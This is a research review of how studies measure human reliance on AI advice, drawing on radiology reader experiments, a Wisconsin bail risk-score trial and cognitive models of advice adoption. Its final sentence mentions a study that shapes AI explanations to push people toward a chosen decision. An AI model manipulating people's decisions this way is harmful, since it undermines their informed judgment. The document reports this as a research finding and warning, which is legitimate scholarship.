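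Longer gaps between readings help reduce memory bias. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) cites a study in which 50 days were enough to remove any conscious memory of the images. It also reviews 110 radiology experiments, 68 of which were open to memory bias. The median gap between readings was 14 days, and in 15 of the 68 experiments every reader saw at least one condition at the same point in the sequence.

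*Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on software that marks suspicious areas of scans, matches the study design to how doctors will use the product. If they will consult the marks only after their own reading, the example it gives is an independent-first study. If the marks will be available throughout the reading, the example is a crossover study, with aided and unaided readings in separate sessions. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions.

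*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a crossover study. The researchers divided brain scans into two sets, and nine readers read one set with AI marks and the other without. At least four weeks later, the readers read both sets again with the conditions swapped. Each session included both conditions, so practice and tiredness affected the two about equally.

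In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, six radiologists read every case first unaided and then, two weeks later, with AI. The study reports shorter reading times with AI, but the radiologists had also had a full session of practice by then. The paper acknowledges that they may have recognised some lesions.

Reversing the order for half the radiologists balances the effects of practice, but it doesn't remove the memory of the advice. Suppose advice raises accuracy by 8 points, and radiologists who see it first keep a quarter of that benefit when they later read without it. They will show a gain of 6 points, the others will show 8, and the study will report an average of 7.

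### Three designs with 227 radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues combined these methods in a single study of chest X-rays, which produced the readings that *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* analyses. The AI gave a probability for each possible finding, and the radiologists reported their own probabilities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Independently of the AI, the researchers varied whether radiologists saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never used. This made four conditions, which they tested in three ways:

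| Design | Radiologists | What each one read | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 patients once each, 15 in each condition | No patient read both with and without AI |
| 2 | 33 | The same 60 patients in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart | Memory of earlier sessions |
| 3 | 35 | 50 patients without AI, then the same 50 with it | AI's effect mixed with that of a second look |

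Two weeks is less than the FDA recommends, but Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the gap was long enough. In the second design, radiologists moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. The order of the conditions had no detectable effect on diagnostic quality, although radiologists became faster as they got used to the software. Estimates based only on the first condition each radiologist met in the first two designs were statistically indistinguishable from the main ones.

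They measured accuracy against the average opinion of five chest specialists and focused on two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the central part of the chest. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average distance between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18 percent, so the AI clearly influenced them. Yet their accuracy did not improve on average, and they took 4 percent longer. Clinical history did make them more accurate.

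The average hides effects in opposite directions. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and got worse when its prediction was uncertain. In the second and third designs, the same radiologist judged the same patient with and without AI. These paired judgments also showed that advice helped radiologists who were unsure without it and harmed those who were confident that nothing was wrong. A comparison with a separate no-AI group could not have shown this, because researchers would not know how sure each radiologist who saw the advice would have been about each patient without it.

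The repeated readings also allowed Agarwal and colleagues to estimate how much weight radiologists gave to each source. They work with odds, so a 20 percent probability is odds of 0.25. In the model that fits best,

log(final odds) = 0.88 × log(own odds) + 0.26 × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction would be if the finding were present than if it were absent. If the two sources are independent, the correct weights are both 1, rather than 0.88 and 0.26. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a finding at 20 percent, and the AI's prediction is four times as likely if the finding is present as if it is absent. The correct weights would raise her estimate to 50 percent, but the estimated weights raise it only to about 30 percent.

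This underweighting can't explain why advice sometimes made radiologists perform worse, since even a small adjustment in the right direction is an improvement. Agarwal and colleagues find that radiologists also treat the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it is based on the same X-ray they examined. If the AI has reacted to a faint shadow that the radiologist already took into account, its prediction may add no new information. In that case, she should keep her estimate at 20 percent, but she raises it to 30. A person can therefore rely too much on an AI in particular cases while relying on it too little overall.

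Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. Their conclusion applies to software that shows probabilities to people who have had only brief training with it. Radiologists who had learned, over months, when the AI adds new information might do better.

### Choosing at random when the advice is wrong

In all these designs, the images on which the program is wrong may differ from the others. In the 100-image example they are harder, since radiologists working alone get 60 percent of them right, compared with 72.5 percent of the rest. The drop in accuracy from 86.25 percent with right advice to 45 percent with wrong advice is therefore partly due to the harder images. Researchers can remove this difference by showing right advice to some people and wrong advice to others on the same image.

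Suppose radiologists get 70 percent of images right on their own, 85 percent with right advice and 52.5 percent with wrong advice. If seeing the program's answer never pushes a radiologist toward the opposite one, the 32.5-point difference between right and wrong advice is the share of images on which radiologists would give the program's answer whether it was right or wrong. Researchers can therefore measure reliance directly without a no-AI group. They would need one to find that right advice raises accuracy by 15 points and wrong advice lowers it by 17.5.

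The drawback is that researchers have to give wrong advice deliberately, so they can't use the method in the care of real patients. The method typically fails when the invented errors are implausible. A real program tends to miss a collapsed lung when the signs are faint, whereas researchers may invent advice that calls an obvious collapse normal. Radiologists will easily reject that advice, and may then distrust the program when it is right. The study would overestimate how well they resist the errors of real software.

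Yan tried to avoid this by building each misleading recommendation around a plausible teaching mistake. Researchers could also find images on which two real programs disagree and choose at random which program's answer to show. On a yes/no question, one of the programs must be wrong, and the error is one that real software made. The results would then apply only to such images, which are probably harder than most.

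A simpler approach is to include more of the cases that one real program got wrong, but the FDA advises against selecting cases by the software's performance. It also warns that readers may behave differently when a study contains more disease than they would see in practice. Their behavior also depends on what they learn about the AI beforehand. In the aneurysm study, the researchers first showed readers five examples that the AI had marked correctly, chosen partly to build trust. Readers might have resisted later false alarms better if they had seen some beforehand.

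### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

Researchers can also randomise whether advice appears in real work, provided that people can do the job without it. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, did this at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. At these hearings, a judge decides whether an arrested person can go free on a signed promise to return to court or must first deposit cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to rate the risk of missing a court date, committing a new crime or committing a violent one. A formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation for or against cash bail.

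Court staff calculated the score for every case, but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. Nobody involved could choose the number, so the assignment was effectively random. In the first 1,891 cases, the printout had little overall effect. The judge required cash bail in 25.2 percent of cases without it and 25.6 percent with it.

It would be easy to conclude that the judge ignored the score. A follow-up, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compares the judge's decisions with the recommendations. An earlier version, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), prints the counts, from which the switch fraction follows as it did for the radiologists:

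| Recommendation | Judge agreed, no printout | Judge agreed, with printout | Disagreements settled in the score's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed promise | 510 of 599 (85.1%) | 543 of 613 (88.6%) | 23% |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) | 15% |
| All cases | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) | 19% |

The score changed the decision in about a fifth of the cases where the judge would otherwise have disagreed with it, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 7 to 31 percent. The figures of 23 and 15 percent are too uncertain to tell apart. By this estimate, the printouts moved about 21 people from cash bail to a signed promise and about 28 the other way, so the overall rate of cash bail hardly changed and understates their influence. Agreement alone would have overstated it, because the judge would have agreed with about 70 percent of the recommendations without seeing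 them.

It is harder to establish whether the decisions improved. A judge can wrongly release someone who then commits a crime, or wrongly require bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Nobody can observe unnecessary bail directly, because nobody knows what that person would have done if released unconditionally. Ben-Michael and colleagues use the trial's random assignment to get around this. Both halves of the trial should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge releases more of these people in one half, unnecessary bail must be lower in that half by the same amount.

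For example, Imai and colleagues report that without the printout, the judge released 211 people who went on to commit a new crime (22.38 percent of 943 cases) and 494 who did not (52.39 percent). With it, the judge released 202 who did (21.31 percent of 948) and 503 who did not (53.06 percent). Harmful releases therefore fell by 1.07 percentage points and unnecessary bail by 0.67, which reduced total errors by 1.74 points. The 95 percent interval runs from about 9 points fewer errors to 5.5 points more, so the difference could easily be chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used slightly updated data and adjusted for differences between cases, also found no significant improvement. They found that following the score in every case would have been worse than the judge's own decisions, mainly because it would have imposed more unnecessary bail.

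The method assumes that the printout affects an arrested person's behaviour only through the judge's decision, and that printouts in earlier cases don't affect later decisions. The second assumption could fail because the same judge worked with and without the score, and could have learned from the printouts which facts go into it. Decisions without a printout would then have drifted towards the recommendations, and the trial would underestimate the score's influence. To make this assumption more credible, the researchers analysed only each person's first case in the study.

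*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the full trial, which ran until the end of 2019. The score again had a modest influence. Among people with the second-highest rating for new crime, 45 percent could leave on a signed promise when the printout was available, compared with 58 percent when it was not. But 28 percent of people in the half with printouts committed a new crime, compared with 27 percent in the other half, and no other outcome changed significantly either. Griffin and colleagues suggest that the score distinguished poorly between high and low risks, and that bail affected the behaviour of only about 5 percent of the people arrested. Even a large influence on the judge's decisions might therefore have had little effect on outcomes.

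They also mention that the prosecution and defence saw the printout whenever the judge did. Some of the score's influence may have come through the lawyers' arguments, so the trial measures the overall effect of introducing the score in court, not just the judge's reliance on it. Other courts seem to have had similar results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research on risk assessment in criminal justice in *Man and Machine* and conclude that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

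## Estimating reliance with a cognitive model

A no-AI group shows how much advice changed people's answers on average, but not which agreements with the AI the advice caused. Tejeda and colleagues estimate this case by case with a cognitive model, a set of equations describing the steps a person takes to reach an answer. They first estimate what each participant would probably have answered alone, given that person's skill and the difficulty of the case. They then infer from the final answers how often participants adopted the AI's answer.

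### The model step by step

Participants answer some cases alone and see the AI's advice from the start on others. From the unaided answers, the researchers estimate θ, the probability that a given person would get a given case right alone:

log(θ ÷ (1 − θ)) = s × a − d

Here *a* is the person's ability, *d* is the difficulty of the case, and *s* is the case's discrimination. When *s* is high, skilled people do much better on that case than unskilled ones. A researcher can use this equation to estimate someone's chance of being right on a case they never answered alone, as long as other people did.

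The model treats all wrong answers as equally likely. If there are *L* possible answers, the probability of each wrong one is

q = (1 − θ) ÷ (L − 1)

The person's confidence, *r*, can be low, medium or high. To predict it, the model adds random noise with standard deviation σ to θ and compares the result with two thresholds, v₁ and v₂. Confidence is low below v₁, high above v₂ and medium in between. The thresholds differ from person to person because some people call themselves confident more readily, and σ differs because some people judge their own accuracy better.

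The person then takes account of the advice. If the AI's answer matches the person's own, the person keeps it. If the two differ, the person adopts the AI's answer with probability α, which corresponds to the switch fraction but varies with the circumstances:

α = f(r, η, k)

Here η is the AI's confidence in its answer, and *k* is the AI program that gave it. The function *f* is a table with a separate value for each combination of three levels of human confidence, four bands of AI confidence and three programs. For each combination, log(α ÷ (1 − α)) varies across participants according to a normal distribution with mean μ, which describes the typical participant, and standard deviation τ.

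Together, these steps give the probability of every possible final answer:

| AI's answer | Person's final answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The AI's answer | θ + (1 − θ) × α |
| Right | One particular wrong answer | q × (1 − α) |
| Wrong | The AI's answer | q + (1 − q) × α |
| Wrong | The right answer | θ × (1 − α) |
| Wrong | One particular other wrong answer | q × (1 − α) |

The formula that Tejeda and colleagues print omits the fourth row, but it follows from the same rule.

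Suppose a radiologist with an ability of 1 reads an X-ray with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0.6. Then s × a − d is 0.4, and θ is about 0.60. The program correctly reports a collapsed lung, and she gives the same answer. If α is 0.5 for her level of confidence and the program's, the probability that she would give this answer anyway is 0.60, and the probability that she would adopt it from the program is 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20. The total probability of agreement is 0.80. Under the model, there is therefore a 0.60 ÷ 0.80, or 75 percent, chance that the agreement was a coincidence and a 25 percent chance that it was due to the program's influence.

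On an easier X-ray, with a difficulty of −1.2, θ would be 0.90. With the same α, the probability that the program influenced her would be 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5 percent. For both images, the researcher can only estimate whether the program influenced her.

The model estimates α from many such observations. If radiologists with a θ of 0.60 agree with correct advice 80 percent of the time, α must be (0.80 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.5. A researcher with a no-AI group makes the same calculation, but the model adjusts it for who read each image and how difficult the image was.

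### Filling in the missing answers

Tejeda and colleagues fit the model in two stages, first estimating ability, difficulty and the confidence thresholds from the unaided answers, then estimating α from the answers given with advice. Between the two stages, according to their appendix, they filled in each missing unaided answer and confidence level with its most likely value.

For the answers, this could cause a serious error. The right answer is the most likely one whenever θ is greater than *q*. On the first X-ray, the researcher would fill in "collapse" as the radiologist's own answer, as if she were certain to give it, and would then attribute her agreement with the program entirely to coincidence. The probabilities in the table avoid this error because they average over every answer she might have given. A researcher who reuses the model should estimate α from those probabilities.

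Confidence is harder to recover because participants rate it when they have advice, which may already have affected the rating. The model has to predict their earlier confidence from θ, so it can't detect that a radiologist felt unusually unsure about one image. If the model shows that unsure people adopt more advice, it means that people adopt more advice on cases they would probably get wrong.

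Because participants seldom chose "medium" confidence, Tejeda and colleagues also required α to change in only one direction as confidence rose. They therefore couldn't have found that people with medium confidence adopt the most advice, or the least.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) provides separate evidence that confidence matters. In an exploratory analysis, people answered and rated their confidence before seeing an AI's answer. They adopted the AI's answer 81.8 percent of the time when they were least confident and 35.9 percent when they were most confident. But they had all recorded a first answer, so the figures may partly reflect reluctance to give up answers they had felt sure of.

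### Two experiments with distorted photographs

Tejeda and colleagues tested the model on a task in which participants sorted photographs of things such as chairs, trucks and bears into 16 categories. The researchers distorted 256 photographs to eight different degrees, so that some were easy to classify and others almost impossible. They trained three versions of an image classifier: A was less accurate than people on average, B about equally accurate and C more accurate. Each participant worked with one version. Its advice appeared as a grid of the 16 categories, with darker shading for those to which it assigned a higher probability.

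In the concurrent experiment, 60 people each classified all 256 photographs in random order. They alternated between runs of 48 photographs with advice and 16 without, so each person gave 192 answers with advice and 64 alone. A typical photograph received about 45 answers with advice and 15 without. In the independent-first experiment, 75 other people each classified 192 photographs, first alone and then with the advice. Participants in both experiments learned the right answer after every photograph.

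Average accuracy with advice was similar in the two orders:

| Classifier | Concurrent | Independent-first |
|---|---|---|
| A, less accurate than people | 57% | 56% |
| B, about as accurate | 62% | 61% |
| C, more accurate | 68% | 65% |

For all three classifiers, the Bayes factor was below 1, so the data fit "no difference" better than "some difference". Tejeda and colleagues conclude that the order doesn't much affect how people use advice, which is a stronger claim than the evidence allows. With only 20 and 25 people per classifier, even identical averages would have given a Bayes factor of about 0.3, or odds of roughly 3 to 1 in favour of no difference. They also don't separate right advice from wrong, so opposite effects on the two could have cancelled out.

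The estimates of reliance also looked similar. The researchers compared α, inferred from the concurrent experiment, with how often people in the other experiment switched when their first answer differed from the classifier's. By both measures, people adopted more advice when they were unsure, when the classifier was confident and when it was more accurate overall. Tejeda and colleagues call the patterns qualitatively the same and acknowledge some quantitative differences, but they don't quantify how close the match was. The similarity supports using the model to find out when people rely on advice more or less, but it is weaker support for a specific estimate, such as that they adopted 40 percent of conflicting advice rather than 50.

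They also tested whether the model could predict answers they had not used to fit it. It reproduced the main patterns but somewhat underestimated how much advice improved accuracy, possibly because it counts only the classifier's top choice as advice. A participant who picked the category with the second-darkest shading may have used the advice, but the model would treat that answer as the participant's own.

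Participants seem to have used the advice sensibly. Given their estimated unaided accuracy, their average pattern of adopting it would beat 97 percent of randomly generated patterns with classifier A, 87 percent with B and 92 percent with C. This standard is easy to meet because many random patterns are absurd, such as following the classifier mainly when its confidence is low. The constant feedback probably helped too, and few workplaces can tell people immediately whether they were right.

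### Why the match doesn't settle the question

A match between the two experiments would be strong evidence for the model if people adopted advice equally often in both orders, but researchers want the model because the order may affect adoption. Suppose people adopt 60 percent of conflicting advice when they see it from the start, and 50 percent when they see it after giving a first answer. If the model underestimates adoption by 10 points, its estimate for the concurrent group will be 50 percent, the same as the rate measured in the other group. A mismatch would be just as ambiguous, since it could come from an error in the model or from a real effect of the order.

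Researchers could test the calculations more directly by running an independent-first experiment and hiding some of the first answers from the analysis. They would estimate each person's ability from the remaining first answers, infer α from the final answers alone, and then uncover the hidden answers to see how often the same people had switched. This would show whether the model correctly separates influence from coincidence, but not whether people form their own judgment when nobody asks for one, because everyone in the experiment would have been asked.

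To test that, researchers need people who see the advice from the start. They could randomize whether the advice on a case is right or wrong to measure reliance without a model, then compare that measure with the model's estimate.

### What the model assumes

The model still requires some unaided answers, but not a first answer on every case. In the concurrent experiment, a quarter of the answers were unaided. A hospital that can't switch its software off would need unaided answers from before it installed the software, or from similar radiologists elsewhere, and would have to assume that radiologists' skill and the difficulty of cases had stayed the same.

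The estimate also depends on which wrong answers people give. Suppose the photograph shows a truck so distorted that 60 percent of people working alone say "truck" and 30 percent say "car", and the classifier also says "car". If people ignore the advice completely, 30 percent of them will still agree with it. The model spreads the 40 percent of wrong answers evenly over 15 categories, so it predicts that only 2.7 percent will agree by coincidence. Its estimate from this photograph alone would be that people adopt 28 percent of conflicting advice, when they adopt none. Researchers can avoid this error by estimating how common each wrong answer is among people without advice.

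Another assumption is that people form a private judgment and then weigh the advice against it. Guo and colleagues make a similar assumption and find it difficult to conceive of reliance without it. Even if the assumption is false, the average α can still be useful, because it compares what people answered with what they would have answered alone. But if a radiologist never formed a judgment, she was never sure or unsure of it, and the link between α and her confidence doesn't describe anything that happened in her mind.

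A more damaging possibility is that people look less carefully when advice is available. Suppose a radiologist would judge 60 percent of images correctly alone, but her own judgment is right only 50 percent of the time when the program's advice is already on the screen. She adopts half of all conflicting advice. On this yes/no task, she agrees with the program 75 percent of the time whether it is right or wrong. Fitting the model with the original 60 percent figure gives an α of 0.15 ÷ 0.40 = 0.38 for the images the program gets right and 0.35 ÷ 0.60 = 0.58 for the ones it gets wrong.

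The table for α doesn't distinguish between right and wrong advice, so as a check, a researcher can estimate a separate rate for each. Berger and colleagues use two rates in their model of AI advice. A higher rate for right advice suggests that people can recognise it by something other than confidence. A higher rate for wrong advice suggests that their own judgment got worse when the advice was on the screen. If both happen at once, the effects can offset each other and leave the two rates similar.

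A radiologist may also miss a fracture because the program's marks draw her attention elsewhere. She never saw the fracture, so she didn't weigh her answer against the program's and switch. If she reports something neither she nor the program would have reported alone, the model has no step that could have produced it.

### Advice that changes the judgment itself

In *Decoding AI's Nudge*, Li, Lu and Yin (2024) model advice as changing how much importance people give to each fact about a case. They don't assume that people reach an answer before they weigh the advice. Their participants used six facts about each patient, including age, body mass index and blood glucose, to decide whether the patient had diabetes. Some participants also received advice from an AI that was right 87 percent of the time.

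Without advice, a person in this model answers "diabetes" if the following score is above zero:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

Each *x* is one of the facts, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each *w* is the weight the person gives it. If the AI immediately recommends "diabetes", every weight changes from *w* to *w* + *c* × δ, where *c* is the AI's confidence and δ is the size of the change. If it recommends "no diabetes", each weight becomes *w* − *c* × δ. The values of δ can differ between facts, but for each person they are all positive (trust in the AI) or all negative (distrust).

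Suppose a participant's score for a patient is −0.5, so she would answer "no diabetes" without advice. The AI recommends "diabetes" with a confidence of 0.9, and the patient's facts, each multiplied by its δ value, add up to 1. Her new score is −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.4, so she answers "diabetes".

For delayed advice, the researchers use the first answer to rule out any weights that would have led to a different answer. They then estimate separate sets of changes for when the AI agrees with the first answer and when it disagrees. Their model therefore allows people to move away from an AI that agrees with them, unlike the model of Tejeda and colleagues.

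The researchers had 202 usable participants: 53 worked alone, 50 received immediate advice, 53 received delayed advice, and 46 saw only which facts had most influenced the AI. For each person with AI help, they fitted the model to half the answers and predicted the other half. The best alternative in the next table is the most accurate of the standard prediction methods they tried:

| | Model of Li, Lu and Yin | Best alternative |
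|---|---|---|
| Immediate advice | 80.0% | 76.8% |
| Delayed advice | 82.5% | 81.2% |
| Influential facts only | 71.5% | 72.8% |

The model predicts behaviour well when people see a recommendation, but this doesn't show that they reconsider the facts. All the facts have values of zero or more, and all the changes to their weights have the same sign, so for someone who trusts the AI, the new weights move the score towards its recommendation. Someone who formed a judgment and then adjusted it would produce much the same answers. The higher figure for delayed advice isn't evidence of greater reliance either, because the researchers gave the model each person's first answer.

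Predicting answers is also easier than measuring influence. Li, Lu and Yin use the average from the group that worked alone to represent everyone's unaided judgment, and it predicted 67.3 percent of unaided answers. A participant who is better than average at the task will agree with an accurate AI more often even without being influenced by it, and the model will count some of that agreement as influence. This could explain their finding that immediate advice influenced reflective thinkers more than intuitive ones. Tejeda and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating each person's ability from that person's unaided answers.

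### Conversations with a chatbot

If people can only keep their own answer or switch to the AI's, correct advice can't lower their accuracy and wrong advice can't raise it. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, give reasons to doubt that this holds when people converse with an AI. They analyse data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models, GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. They estimate two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI, rather than a rate of adoption.

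People did better with the language model than without it, even on questions that it couldn't solve alone. In simulations from the fitted cognitive model, about 5 percent of answers went from right to wrong even though the AI's answer was right. Neither result could come from switching to the AI's answer. A person might instead use a chatbot's explanation to work out an answer that the chatbot got wrong, or misunderstand an explanation that was correct.

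This evidence has two weaknesses. A question counted as one the AI couldn't solve if the AI answered it correctly at most half the time in separate tests, so the AI may still have given the right answer in the conversation. Harmful switches were identified by comparing simulated answers with and without AI, so some may be due to chance variation in the simulation. To apply a keep-or-switch model to a chatbot, a researcher would need to record what the chatbot told each person.

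For comparison, Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people saw fixed advice with explanations. On all 23 questions the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people working alone, as a keep-or-switch model predicts. So Tejeda and colleagues' model may still suit software that shows a label, even if it doesn't suit a conversation.

In the same reanalysis, Riedl and Weidmann use only answers given with advice to estimate each person's average performance and how much better that person does when the AI is right than when it is wrong. They call half of this difference "deference". Deference varied between people about half as much as average performance did for book reviews, and nearly as much for beer reviews and law school admission questions.

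These figures may overstate how much people differ in their reliance. Someone who struggles with the questions the AI gets wrong will do better when the AI is right, even without seeing its answers. Running the same calculation on the 283 people who worked alone would test this. If it finds a similar spread among them, deference can't explain most of the spread in these figures.

In open-ended work, *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) measures reliance on written advice by how similar the advice is to the text the person finally submitted. Similarity was lower among people who were confident in their own planning and higher among those who were confident in the AI. But a person could write a similar plan without seeing the advice, just as two radiologists can independently give the same diagnosis. To estimate how much of the similarity comes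 from the advice, a researcher could measure how similar the advice is to plans by people who never saw it.

Researchers also use models of behaviour to decide what to show people. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 use each fact in a case to write an argument for an AI's prediction. Showing people all the arguments, or a random sequence of them, didn't significantly improve their decisions. The researchers then modelled how each argument affected people's decisions and used the model to choose which to show. This made people more accurate and reduced overreliance. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) uses the same approach to push people towards a chosen decision, so a model that predicts reliance well can also help someone exploit it.
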